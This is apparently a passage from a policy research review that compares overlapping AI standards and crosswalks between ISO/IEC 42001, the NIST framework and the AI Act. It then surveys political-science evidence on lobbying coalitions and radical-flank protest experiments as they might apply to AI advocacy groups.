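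IEEE (2025) reported its own figure when the Exchange Database opened. The database has since grown by roughly a quarter, but standards bodies submit their own entries and new bodies can join, so some of the growth may come from older documents. A company would not have to follow most of the entries. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* explains that they include technical reports, papers and guides as well as standards, and ITU adds that some are drafts.

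These items also do not all compete with one another. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the bodies' work as a "layered stack" of telecommunications specifications, general management standards and guides to ethical practice. ITU has an interest in this description because it runs the shared catalogue and is one of the bodies listed there, but its examples support the description. They include an ITU framework for machine learning in communications networks and an IEEE process for handling ethical concerns during design, neither of which could replace the other.

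SC 42 and its European counterpart overlap much more. In Luxembourg's data sheet, many of their standards have titles covering almost the same subjects ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

| Subject | SC 42 | CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970, draft | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105, draft guidance | prEN 18229-3 |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | prEN 18283 |
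| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | prEN 18284 |
| Conformity assessment | ISO/IEC 42007, draft | prEN 18285 |

Documents with matching titles can differ in content. SC 42's document on bias deals with two types of machine learning task, classification and regression, while the European draft sets requirements for AI systems in general. SC 42 is also writing guidance on human oversight, which may help a company design a system, but an auditor cannot certify compliance with guidance. JRC (2023), a report from the European Commission's research centre, compared IEEE and ISO/IEC standards and looked for ways they could complement each other under the AI Act, including on bias.

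An inventory also makes organisations look more separate than they are. According to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), the agency contributes to more than a dozen SC 42 projects and edits one on reporting AI incidents. A list that attributes NIST's framework and SC 42's standards to two rival bodies would omit this overlap.

### Crowded subjects with gaps

Even a large number of standards can leave some subjects poorly covered. In March 2026, a standards project called ASCET published a scan of AI standards. ASTM International (2026), the standards body whose vice president leads the project, says the scan combined standards databases, strategy documents and advice from government, industry and academia. According to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), standards were "lacking, insufficient, or fragmented" on bias, the origin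 and history of data, and how people interact with AI.

Bias is on this list even though SC 42 has published a document about it and the European committee is drafting another. The scan's definition of a gap includes fragmentation, so a subject can qualify either when nobody has written a standard or when several bodies have written standards that don't fit together. A new standard could fill the first kind of gap but might worsen the second.

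Other gaps exist because the science isn't ready. NIST considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready for standardisation, but says that energy use and test datasets need more scientific work first. It says explainability and the design of human-AI interaction need "significant foundational work". More standards bodies would not fix that, and could publish too early. SC 42 already has a 2025 document on approaches to explainability, so a published document doesn't mean that experts know how to measure its subject.

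ASCET's organisers also have reasons to find gaps. ASTM writes standards, ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and the project, which NIST partly funds, aims to strengthen American leadership in standards. Their list of gaps would be more convincing if companies that had tried to follow the existing standards on bias reported the same problems.

### How a crosswalk works

Titles and counts cannot show whether two documents require the same thing. An influential 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines found that they appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant. Definitions of AI also differ: NIST's slides quote an ISO/IEC definition that refers to "human-defined objectives", while the OECD's covers objectives that are "explicit or implicit". A system that pursues a goal nobody stated fits the OECD definition more clearly than the ISO/IEC one.

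A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement in one document to its nearest equivalents in others. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to build one. The paper compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, for use in transport systems that combine vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computing.

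They first split each document into single obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 62 from NIST and 37 from the AI Act, or 154 in total. They labelled each one by subject, by type of duty and by the evidence it requires. Then they put similar pairs through three tests:

- **Intent:** do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a list of risks?
- **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor checking either obligation?
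- **Strictness:** would everything that satisfies one obligation also satisfy the other?

A pair of obligations becomes one requirement unless it fails the intent test. If the pair passes that test but fails the evidence test, the merged requirement still needs two documents.

Under the strictness test, obligation A is stricter than obligation B if every way of satisfying A also satisfies B, but not the reverse. For example, a company that reviews its risks every month also satisfies a rule that requires a yearly review, so the monthly rule is stricter and can stand for both. But if one rule requires a monthly review by staff and the other requires a yearly review by an outsider, neither is stricter. The merged requirement then has to include both reviews, and the company saves little.

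Butt and colleagues reduced the 154 obligations to 12 combined requirements. They estimated that a company could prove compliance with 20 documents instead of 37, a cut of 46%. Sixteen of the 20 would serve all three frameworks.

Butt and colleagues linked each of the 154 obligations to at least one combined requirement, but some had no counterpart and were attached to the nearest requirement as extensions. One example is an AI Act provision that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The researchers had also removed about 18 items before they started. Eight were AI Act duties concerning certification bodies, market authorities and marking procedures, and the other ten came from NIST and concerned organisational profiles and engagement with stakeholders. Leaving them out makes sense for engineers, but an advocacy group might consider stakeholder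 engagement the most important part of NIST's framework.

The number 12 also depends on how broadly one defines a requirement, so a lower number does not mean that the underlying documents have more in common. Butt and colleagues mention two other recent sets of AI controls, one containing 39 and the other 42.

Butt and colleagues' mapping also needs an outside check. Software confirmed that every obligation links to a combined requirement, but it cannot check whether a person matched the right clauses. They plan to test whether independent coders agree, but have not yet done so. Some of their references to ISO/IEC 42001's annex also don't fit the nine areas they say it contains, so a company should check each link against the standard before relying on it.

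### Risk assessment in three documents

All three documents require a risk assessment, so that requirement looks easy to merge. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the same documents and explains what each one regulates. The table combines that comparison with the clauses that Butt and colleagues matched.

| | ISO/IEC 42001, Clause 6.1 | NIST framework, MAP 5.1–5.2 | AI Act, Article 9 |
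|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, can be certified | Voluntary, no certification | Binding |
| Subject | The organisation's way of managing AI | Risks of AI in its setting | A particular high-risk system |
| Timing | A repeating cycle of planning and review | Throughout the system's life | Continuous, throughout the system's life |
| How it determines risk | The organisation's own assessment | Analysis and measurement in context | Legal categories based on intended use |
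| Typical evidence | Audit trail and certificate | The organisation's own records | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |

For example, a bank might build a system to score loan applicants, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. Its staff might notice that the system underrates people with short credit histories and record this in a risk register. An ISO auditor would mainly check that the bank followed its own process, made someone responsible for the problem and reviewed it. Someone applying the NIST framework would ask how likely and how serious the harm is for this bank's applicants. An authority enforcing the AI Act would want evidence about this particular system and signs that the bank had kept assessing the risk from design onwards.

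One well-kept register could supply much of this. Butt and colleagues build the combined requirement around Article 9, which they consider the strictest because it requires a continuous process. This seems right on timing, since a register that the bank updates continuously would also satisfy a rule that requires periodic reviews.

Clause 6.1 can be stricter than Article 9 about which systems must be assessed. The bank could meet Article 9 by following it for the loan system, without ever assessing the chatbot that answers customers' questions. It would then fail Clause 6.1 if the chatbot falls within the management system that the bank wants certified. By Butt and colleagues' own test, neither obligation contains the other, so the merged requirement should demand both. Their paper is also inconsistent, because its decision table gives the risk register as an example of interchangeable obligations,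 while the text describes Article 9 as stricter.

The three assessments can also reach different conclusions about the same system. The bank may measure the remaining risk as low, but the system is still high-risk under the law because of its purpose. Dhiman recommends recording each conclusion separately. A register with a single column for risk level could let the bank's low measurement hide a legal duty.

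### Similar wording, different evidence

ISO/IEC 42001 requires "documented information" in general terms, while the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, including training methods, datasets, design choices and evaluation procedures. Butt and colleagues merged 18 obligations on documentation into one. A company that follows the AI Act's list could satisfy all three frameworks with one file, but a file written only for an ISO auditor might fall far short of the Act.

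The requirements for human oversight are harder to merge. The AI Act describes in detail how a person must be able to intervene in a system's operation, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to manage and document oversight as a process. The combined requirement keeps both because a company could meet one without the other, for example by installing a good stop button but documenting no process.

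Data rules look alike for a different reason, because data quality and bias both concern datasets. Butt and colleagues split them into two requirements because checking whether a dataset is complete differs from checking whether a model treats groups unfairly, but they think one report could cover both. In this case, a company would find more overlap in paperwork than the wording suggests.

Treating an ISO certificate as proof of legal compliance would be the most serious mistake, and Dhiman calls it a category error. The certificate shows that an organisation runs a proper management system, but the AI Act also sets requirements for each high-risk system. The certificate also does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard.

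### From shared subjects to wasted effort

Of these comparisons, the cut from 37 documents to 20 comes closest to measuring wasted effort. But Butt and colleagues drew up the list of 37 rather than counting a company's files, and the cut ranged from 25% to 50% across their four example transport systems. Documents also differ in length, and a company may already reuse text from one in another. Butt and colleagues say their results describe the structure of the catalogue and do not show that a company using it would be ready for an audit.

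Dhiman's scheme is also untested. He proposes applying it to a set of real AI systems and measuring how many duplicated controls and documents it removes, compared with running three separate programmes. It would also be useful to measure staff hours, because merging two short forms saves little time if the difficult work is testing the model. NIST (2026) has published examples of how researchers could evaluate the impact of AI standards, which would help show whether the time spent on a standard changes the systems.

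Even if overlapping standards waste companies' effort, the bodies that write them may not have lost influence. Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, which gave both overlapping documents legal weight. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. NIST also reports that other standards refer to its framework, which suggests that a standard can spread the ideas of an earlier document on the same subject.

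A standards body is more likely to lose influence when it shares experts with another. Luxembourg's national commission on AI standards has 28 delegates, who can take part in both SC 42 and the European committee. In July 2026, those committees together had 83 standards in development, about three per delegate. The delegates don't have to follow every draft, and may save time by raising the same point in both committees. Attendance records and comments on the drafts could show whether work on the European standards has taken experts away from the international ones.

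## Statistical studies of lobbying coalitions

Comparing two organisations' texts can show that they want the same thing, but not whether officials respond more when both ask for it. Political scientists have studied this by collecting many policy decisions, recording who lobbied on each, and checking which combinations of groups tended to get their way. The main studies cover policy fields other than AI, mostly in the US federal government between 1999 and 2015. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether a coalition gains from being large, varied or united arises because they measure different things.

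### Money and allies in government

Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 federal policy issues from 1999 to 2002. They grouped the lobbyists on each issue into "sides" that wanted the same outcome. The members of a side might work together closely or not know of one another. Most issues had two sides, though some had as many as seven.

Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, and 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. After two years, policy had stayed the same on 68 of the 98 issues, so people defending existing policy usually won. Seventeen issues had only one side, and having no opponents was a good predictor of failure, perhaps because nobody bothers to oppose a proposal that is unlikely to succeed.

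Money may still matter despite the 5% figure. If both sides have wealthy members, their spending may cancel out, and a side that stopped spending might start to lose. The study also covers only issues somebody was already lobbying on, so it misses any that never got that far because their supporters had no money.

Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, note that the side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won only 50%. Using the same data, they found that officials deciding whether to lead on an issue respond to the total resources on a side and to the prominent officials already on it, but hardly at all to the resources of any single group. An additional group could therefore help its allies by making their side look stronger, even if its own meetings persuaded nobody.

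But Mahoney and Baumgartner also argue that officials choose issues where they expect to win. An official who chose well would usually win, even without ever changing an outcome, so the 78% figure is weak evidence of how much an official's support helps.

### How selection creates a false effect

Groups choose their issues, so a study can find that bills backed by coalitions pass more often even when the coalitions have no effect. Suppose a legislature considers 100 bills. Fifty are popular, and 60% of these pass. The other 50 are unpopular, and 20% of these pass. Diverse coalitions back 80% of the popular bills and 20% of the unpopular ones, but have no effect on any of them. The bills they back still pass 52% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

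| | Popular bills | Unpopular bills | Total passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse backing (50 bills) | 40, of which 24 pass | 10, of which 2 pass | 26 | 52% |
| No diverse backing (50 bills) | 10, of which 6 pass | 40, of which 8 pass | 14 | 28% |

Bills with diverse backing pass almost twice as often as other bills, although the coalitions did nothing to help them pass. A researcher who knew which bills were popular could compare bills of similar popularity, and the gap would disappear.

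Researchers have only rough measures of popularity. Suppose a poll misclassifies 20% of the bills. Among the bills it labels popular, 58% of those with diverse backing pass, against 40% of the rest. Among the bills it labels unpopular, the rates are 40% and 22%. Controlling for the poll reduces the false effect only from 24 percentage points to about 18.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose that groups build diverse coalitions mainly for unpopular bills, backing 80% of them but only 20% of popular ones, and that this backing raises any bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Bills with diverse backing would then pass 38% of the time and the others 52%, so the coalitions would look harmful even though they improved the chances of every bill they supported.

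### Diversity and size in Congress

In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) tested whether the diversity of a lobbying coalition was related to its success, using 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The non-profit Maplight had recorded which organisations publicly supported or opposed each bill. Lorenz counted a bill as successful if a committee considered amendments to it or sent it to the full chamber. Most bills never reach this early stage.

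He measured each side's "interest diversity" by counting how many of 430 categories of industries and causes it included. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a consumer group count as three. He then subtracted the opponents' score from the supporters'.

An increase in coalition diversity from one standard deviation below average to one above, or about 18 more industries or causes, was associated with a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of committee consideration. The same increase in the net number of supporting organisations, or about 43 more, was associated with a 10.8 point lower chance. The estimated difference for campaign contributions was small and not statistically significant.

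The result for size compares bills whose supporters are equally diverse, so the extra organisations come from industries or causes already represented on that side. Lorenz's model also includes the total number of groups on a bill and how evenly matched the two sides are. A new supporter changes both, so calculating how it would change the odds of committee consideration requires combining his coefficients.

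| Where the new supporter comes from | Supporters already equal or outnumber opponents | Opponents outnumber supporters |
|---|---|---|
| An industry or cause already on its side | −1.2% | +2.4% |
| A new industry or cause | +2.1% | +5.8% |

Lorenz calculates only the first of these figures, and the other three follow from the same model. They suggest that a group much like its allies slightly hurts a side that is ahead and slightly helps one that is behind. Several AI safety groups would probably fall into one or two of Lorenz's categories, and if so, a fifth would add less to a well-supported bill than a teachers' union or an insurers' association would.

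All four effects are small compared with the effect of who sponsors the bill. A bill from a majority-party member of the relevant committee has about 12 times the odds of committee consideration of one from a minority-party member outside it. By Lorenz's estimates, a coalition would need about 76 more industries or causes to make up the difference. He concludes that lobbying probably helps decide which of the majority's bills a committee considers, but cannot overcome a sponsor's weak position.

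The results may also reflect how Maplight collected its data. It chose bills partly because they had advanced, so committees had approved 21% of the bills in its records, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz argues that such selection tends to understate effects. A bill's progress may also attract new supporters, in which case success would be making its coalition more diverse. Lorenz controls for the total number of groups and sees no reason why latecomers should consistently come from new industries and support the bill. That is plausible, but his counts do not separate positions taken before the committee acted from those taken afterwards.

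Popularity remains the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Lorenz controls for the number of legislators who co-sponsored each bill, but this is a rough measure. His own explanation is that committee chairs dislike wasting time on bills that will fail later, and treat diverse support as a sign that a bill can succeed. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he reports that diverse support mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, because chairs then find it harder to predict a bill's chances. This pattern fits his explanation, but it would also appear if bills with cross-party appeal did relatively well under divided government and attracted diverse supporters.

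Lorenz illustrates the argument with two Republican bills from 2017. More organisations opposed that year's tax cut than supported it, but its supporters represented a wider range of interests, and it passed. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents were much more diverse than its supporters. The contrast is striking because Republicans had long promised both, but we cannot separate the effect of the coalitions from the other differences between health care and tax by comparing only two bills.

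### Size and agreement in agency rules

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) analysed comments that organisations jointly signed on nearly 350 US federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Larger and wealthier coalitions also had more influence.

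This seems to contradict Lorenz on size and Baumgartner and colleagues on money, but agencies and committee chairs make different kinds of decisions. A chair decides whether a bill deserves time and needs to know who else will support it. An agency is already writing a rule and needs arguments and data to defend it, which a large, wealthy coalition can pay people to supply. Nelson and Yackee (2012), also studying agency rules, found that coalitions were influential when they showed consensus and included members who could provide technical information.

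Agreement may matter more for agencies as well. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft rules. They found that lobbying was associated with changes to a rule during the review, and they theorize that lobbying works especially well there when the groups agree.

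In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, by contrast, having no opponents was a bad sign. The two ideas are compatible. A regulation under review is likely to be issued in some form, so officials can easily grant a request that nobody opposes, whereas a bill in Congress may have no opponents because nobody expects it to pass.

This suggests that an AI group's best partners depend on the decision it wants to influence. A group that wants a committee to take up a liability bill may gain most from supporters outside the AI field. If it wants an agency to change a definition in a technical rule, it may do better with allies who agree on the wording and can show that it works. Members of a broad coalition may have too little in common to agree on more than a general phrase.

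### When diversity helps and when it hurts

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, found that whether diversity helps a lobbying coalition depends on how much attention the issue receives. She studied 122 coalitions working on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each coalition attained its policy preferences. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than less diverse ones on issues that were salient among lobbyists, but less successful on issues with low salience.

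Her explanation is that on a busy issue, politicians worry about the consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, so an alliance between, say, a business association and a charity reassures them. She adds that competition from other lobbyists gives its members a reason to overcome their differences. On a quiet issue, working together still takes effort, but politicians have less need for reassurance.

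Dwidar, by contrast, found that coalitions had more influence over agency rules when salience was low. The two findings can both be true because Junk studied when diverse coalitions do better than uniform ones, while Dwidar studied when coalitions in general do well. An example with invented success rates shows how.

| | Quiet issues | Busy issues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coalitions | 50% | 20% | 35% |
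| Diverse coalitions | 45% | 35% | 40% |

Diverse and less diverse coalitions both do better on quiet issues, as Dwidar found. Diversity helps only on busy issues, as Junk found, and is a disadvantage on quiet ones. Diverse coalitions also do better on average, which agrees with Dwidar's other result, but the average alone doesn't show the disadvantage on quiet issues.

"Salience" can also mean different things. Junk measured it by lobbyists' activity, which can be intense on an issue the public has never heard of. Mahoney and Baumgartner looked at news coverage and found that officials avoid leading on issues with too much coverage or extreme partisan conflict. An AI group that generates headlines may therefore make politicians both more concerned with broad support and less willing to lead.

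If Junk's result applies to AI, coalition diversity should help most on crowded issues, such as the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which a broad coalition opposed. It should help least on obscure issues, where a few specialists may do better without partners they have to persuade. However, Junk studied 50 issues in five European democracies, and American legislators may respond differently.

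### Who does the work in a coalition

A coalition's list of members is a poor guide to how much each one contributes. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied 171 prominent groups and 74 coalitions in American health policy. They asked a representative of each coalition, usually its coordinator, to name the members that led it, with or without a formal position.

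The average coalition had about 14 members from the sample, and its representative named fewer than four of them as leaders. The share named as leaders was 5% in the Coalition to Fight Sexually Transmitted Diseases and two-thirds in a business-led coalition on health insurance. Olson's account of free riding would predict many passive members. But a member that only lends its name still adds an industry or a cause to the list, which is enough to count toward Lorenz's measure of diversity.

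Heaney and Leifeld examined whether groups contribute more when their partners have ties to different parties. They had asked 95 congressional staff members which groups they dealt with regularly and considered reliable. A group's partisan score was the number of Republican staff who named it minus the number of Democratic staff who did, and a coalition's partisan diversity was the standard deviation of its members' scores. Diversity ranged from 1.3 to 9.8, and each additional point was associated with about 30% higher odds that a member would be recognised as a leader. For a member with a 25% chance of being recognised, a one-point increase would correspond to a chance of about 30%.

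The result held in every version of their model, including those that treated a coalition's founders separately. Other kinds of diversity, such as in members' age or lobbying budgets, were not significantly associated with leadership. The link between partisan diversity and leadership was stronger on controversial issues, which fits Junk's idea that outside pressure helps dissimilar partners cooperate.

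Groups were also more likely to lead if they already shared other coalitions with their partners, but this finding is less certain because it depended on controlling for how many coalitions each group belonged to. In two of the four main models, members of larger coalitions were less likely to be recognised as leaders.

These results concern effort, which does not guarantee success. They also rely on the opinion of one person in each coalition. Heaney and Leifeld acknowledge that mixing Republican and Democratic groups may make each member's contribution easier to notice without making it larger. Even so, the study weakens the objection that partners in a bipartisan coalition will be too wary of each other to do much. This is relevant to AI causes with supporters in both parties, such as opposition to data centres.

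### Joint and separate lobbying

The word "coalition" covers different arrangements in these studies, which makes it hard to tell whether groups gain anything by coordinating.

| Study | Sample | What counts as acting together | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 98 US federal issues | Wanting the same outcome | Getting that outcome |
| Lorenz | 4,757 bills in Congress | Taking the same public position | Committee consideration |
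| Haeder and Yackee | Over 1,500 US regulations | Lobbying for the same change | Change during White House review |
| Dwidar | Nearly 350 US agency rules | Signing the same comment | Agency favouring the recommendations |
| Junk | 122 coalitions in five European countries | Lobbying actively as a coalition | Preference attainment |
| Heaney and Leifeld | 74 US health coalitions | Joining a named coalition | Recognition as a leader |

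In Lorenz's data, ten organisations that never spoke to one another would count the same as ten that met every week, as long as they took the same positions. His results therefore support having varied allies but don't show whether to form a coalition with them. The same is true of the sides in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. Dwidar, Junk, and Heaney and Leifeld did study organisations that worked together, but they mainly compared coalitions with other coalitions.

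Two early studies, by Haider-Markel (2006) and by Mahoney and Baumgartner (2004), found either no correlation or a negative one between using a coalition and lobbying success. This could mean that the drawbacks of coalitions outweigh their benefits, but it could also mean that groups form them when they expect to lose. Dwidar offers a possible reason in *Power to the partner*, arguing that organisations representing minorities form coalitions to compensate for the high cost of lobbying agencies. If weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions, the coalitions will look less effective than they are.

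There is also a theoretical argument for working together openly. Lorenz draws on the political scientist Robin Phinney, who argues that a diverse coalition's message is credible partly because such a coalition is hard to maintain. If an AI safety group and a trade union send separate letters, their agreement might be coincidental or brief. After they have kept a joint campaign going for a year, legislators can infer that both care about the result. This benefit depends on the partners normally disagreeing. Two groups with the same funder and similar staff would find a joint campaign easy to maintain, so it would be weaker evidence that they care, much as the correlated endorsements in the earlier example carried less information than independent ones.

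Testing this would require comparing similar groups that made the same request jointly in some cases and separately in others. Researchers could find such groups through written comments. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, uses computational methods to identify lobbying coalitions in agency rulemaking, then codes by hand whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. A similar method could separate groups that signed one comment from groups that independently asked for the same change.

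### Applying these methods to AI policy

Neither of the quantitative studies of AI lobbying described earlier, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* and *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, directly tests how overlap between groups affects their influence. Such a test would have to link the groups on each side of a proposal to what officials then decided. The submissions these studies analyse would be a useful starting point, since they record who asked for what.

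Citations are another source of data, especially on research institutes that do little lobbying. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about two million policy documents from more than 200 American think tanks and 100 government organisations. When government documents cited outside policy work that drew on science, they cited think tanks more than any other source. Congressional committees relied more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and on right-leaning ones under Republican control.

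Think tanks also mostly cited their own side, with citations between institutes of the same ideology about five times as common as citations across the ideological divide. Two AI institutes with similar views could therefore be duplicating each other's work for one party, while an institute that repeated the analysis for the other party might reach new readers. Documents that cited scientific research were less segregated by ideology, but this may be because they covered less divisive questions. A citation does not show that a document changed anyone's mind, and the data end in 2021, before most of the new AI groups existed.

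Repeating Lorenz's study with AI bills would require about 730 of them, half with diverse support and half without. That sample would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if committees consider 30% of bills with diverse support and 21% of bills without it, a gap close to the one Lorenz estimated. Reaching that number would probably mean including state bills, which legislators often copy from other states. Ten versions of one bill, backed by the same national groups, provide much less information than ten separate bills, so the study would need considerably more than 730.

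## Experiments on how one group changes the reception of another

Lobbying studies cannot easily separate a coalition's effect from the popularity of the bills it chose to back. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which groups each participant reads about. Differences in opinion larger than chance would explain can then be attributed to what participants read. But most participants are members of the public who read a few paragraphs and answer questions immediately, whereas legislators hear from many groups and may decide months later.

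### Radical tactics and radical demands

In theory, a radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable or damage its reputation. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about two invented groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and either moderate or radical tactics, making four versions. The second group was moderate, and its description stayed the same.

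In the climate experiment, the radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Activists with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Those with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins.

| Version of the first group | Support for the moderate second group, animal rights (1–7) | Support for the moderate second group, climate (100-point scale) |
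|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 points in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person read about radical tactics and another read about moderate ones, the first person would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time. Participants in the climate experiment also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events.

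Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. PauseAI US makes a radical demand, a halt to AI development, but relies on lobbying, public meetings and legal protest, so its closest equivalent in the table is the group with radical demands and moderate tactics. The moderate group got slightly more support alongside that group than alongside one that was moderate in both ways, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. The evidence for a radical flank effect therefore comes from tactics that PauseAI US avoids. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to their carefully written aims.

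In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times as much as they raised support for the moderate group.

Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments compare the effect of a radical second group with that of a moderate one. They didn't measure how people would have judged the original moderate group on its own, and therefore can't show what happens when a new group joins a movement. Participants also read about the groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have sharpened the contrast.

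No one tried to persuade the participants that the two groups were really one, a tactic political opponents often use. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes attempts by the British government and right-leaning media to connect the disruptive climate group Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party. Simpson and colleagues expect such attempts to weaken the benefit to moderates, or in extreme cases reverse it. An opponent of ARI could similarly present it as the respectable branch of PauseAI US.

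### Later experiments

The largest later test found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Different groups read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a control group served as the baseline. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger drops for more extreme actions.

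This result is unlikely to be bad luck. If the French researchers divided their sample equally, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough for a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. French people may react differently from the participants in the earlier experiments, or the descriptions may have created less contrast between the groups.

Smaller experiments are less informative. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed participants invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but reduced support for the radicals in the American one. Even with only two conditions, an experiment with 485 people would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting an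 effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations. Studies that small often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

Researchers also disagree about whether radical tactics hurt the cause as well as the group that uses them. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies or animal welfare in general. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruptive protest could alienate people from the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider movement. A survey experiment by Joly found that people disliked obstructive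 climate protests but did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals.

On balance, the loss to the radical group is well established. The gain for moderates is small and does not always appear, and the French experiment suggests it may depend heavily on the country or the exact comparison.

### A motorway protest before and after

Studies of real protests are more realistic but less controlled. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, knew of the plan in advance and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey the same people before and after. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 completed the second. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

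According to Social Change Lab's own write-up, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. For each additional point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth was 0.09 points higher and identification with the group was 0.14 points higher. Both relationships were statistically significant.

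At face value, these estimates imply a very small effect. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would add about 0.02 points to average support for Friends of the Earth. Support actually rose by 0.06 points, so the protest would explain about a third of the increase. Berglund and colleagues similarly say that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

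The study had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight. Someone who followed the news closely might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the summit. Social Change Lab argues that the summit should also have raised such a person's support for climate policies, yet growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to growing support for policies, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. This makes the summit a less likely explanation for the link with Friends of the Earth. However, a moderate organisation that gains supporters without gaining support for its policies may be no closer to changing the law.

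Social Change Lab preregistered its analysis and published its data. It has since accepted money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which also funds disruptive climate groups, so independent replications would be especially useful.

### How the audience and the passage of time matter

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied how eight German news outlets covered a moderate climate group, Fridays for Future, and a radical one, Last Generation. They used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, and checked samples against human judgements. They then tested whether coverage of Last Generation predicted more favourable attitudes to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did.

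In the short term, coverage of Last Generation predicted more favourable attitudes to the moderates in news articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but less favourable attitudes in comments on right-leaning outlets. Over longer periods, cumulative coverage did not predict better attitudes to the moderates, and it predicted slightly worse ones in comments on left-leaning outlets. Because the coverage was not randomly assigned, other events could have influenced both the coverage and the comments. People who comment on news sites are also unlikely to represent all readers.

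The split between left and right conflicts with Simpson and colleagues, who found the same effect among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Such a split would matter to an AI group that works with both American parties, because an average effect near zero could hide that radical protest helped the group with one party's voters and hurt it with the other's.

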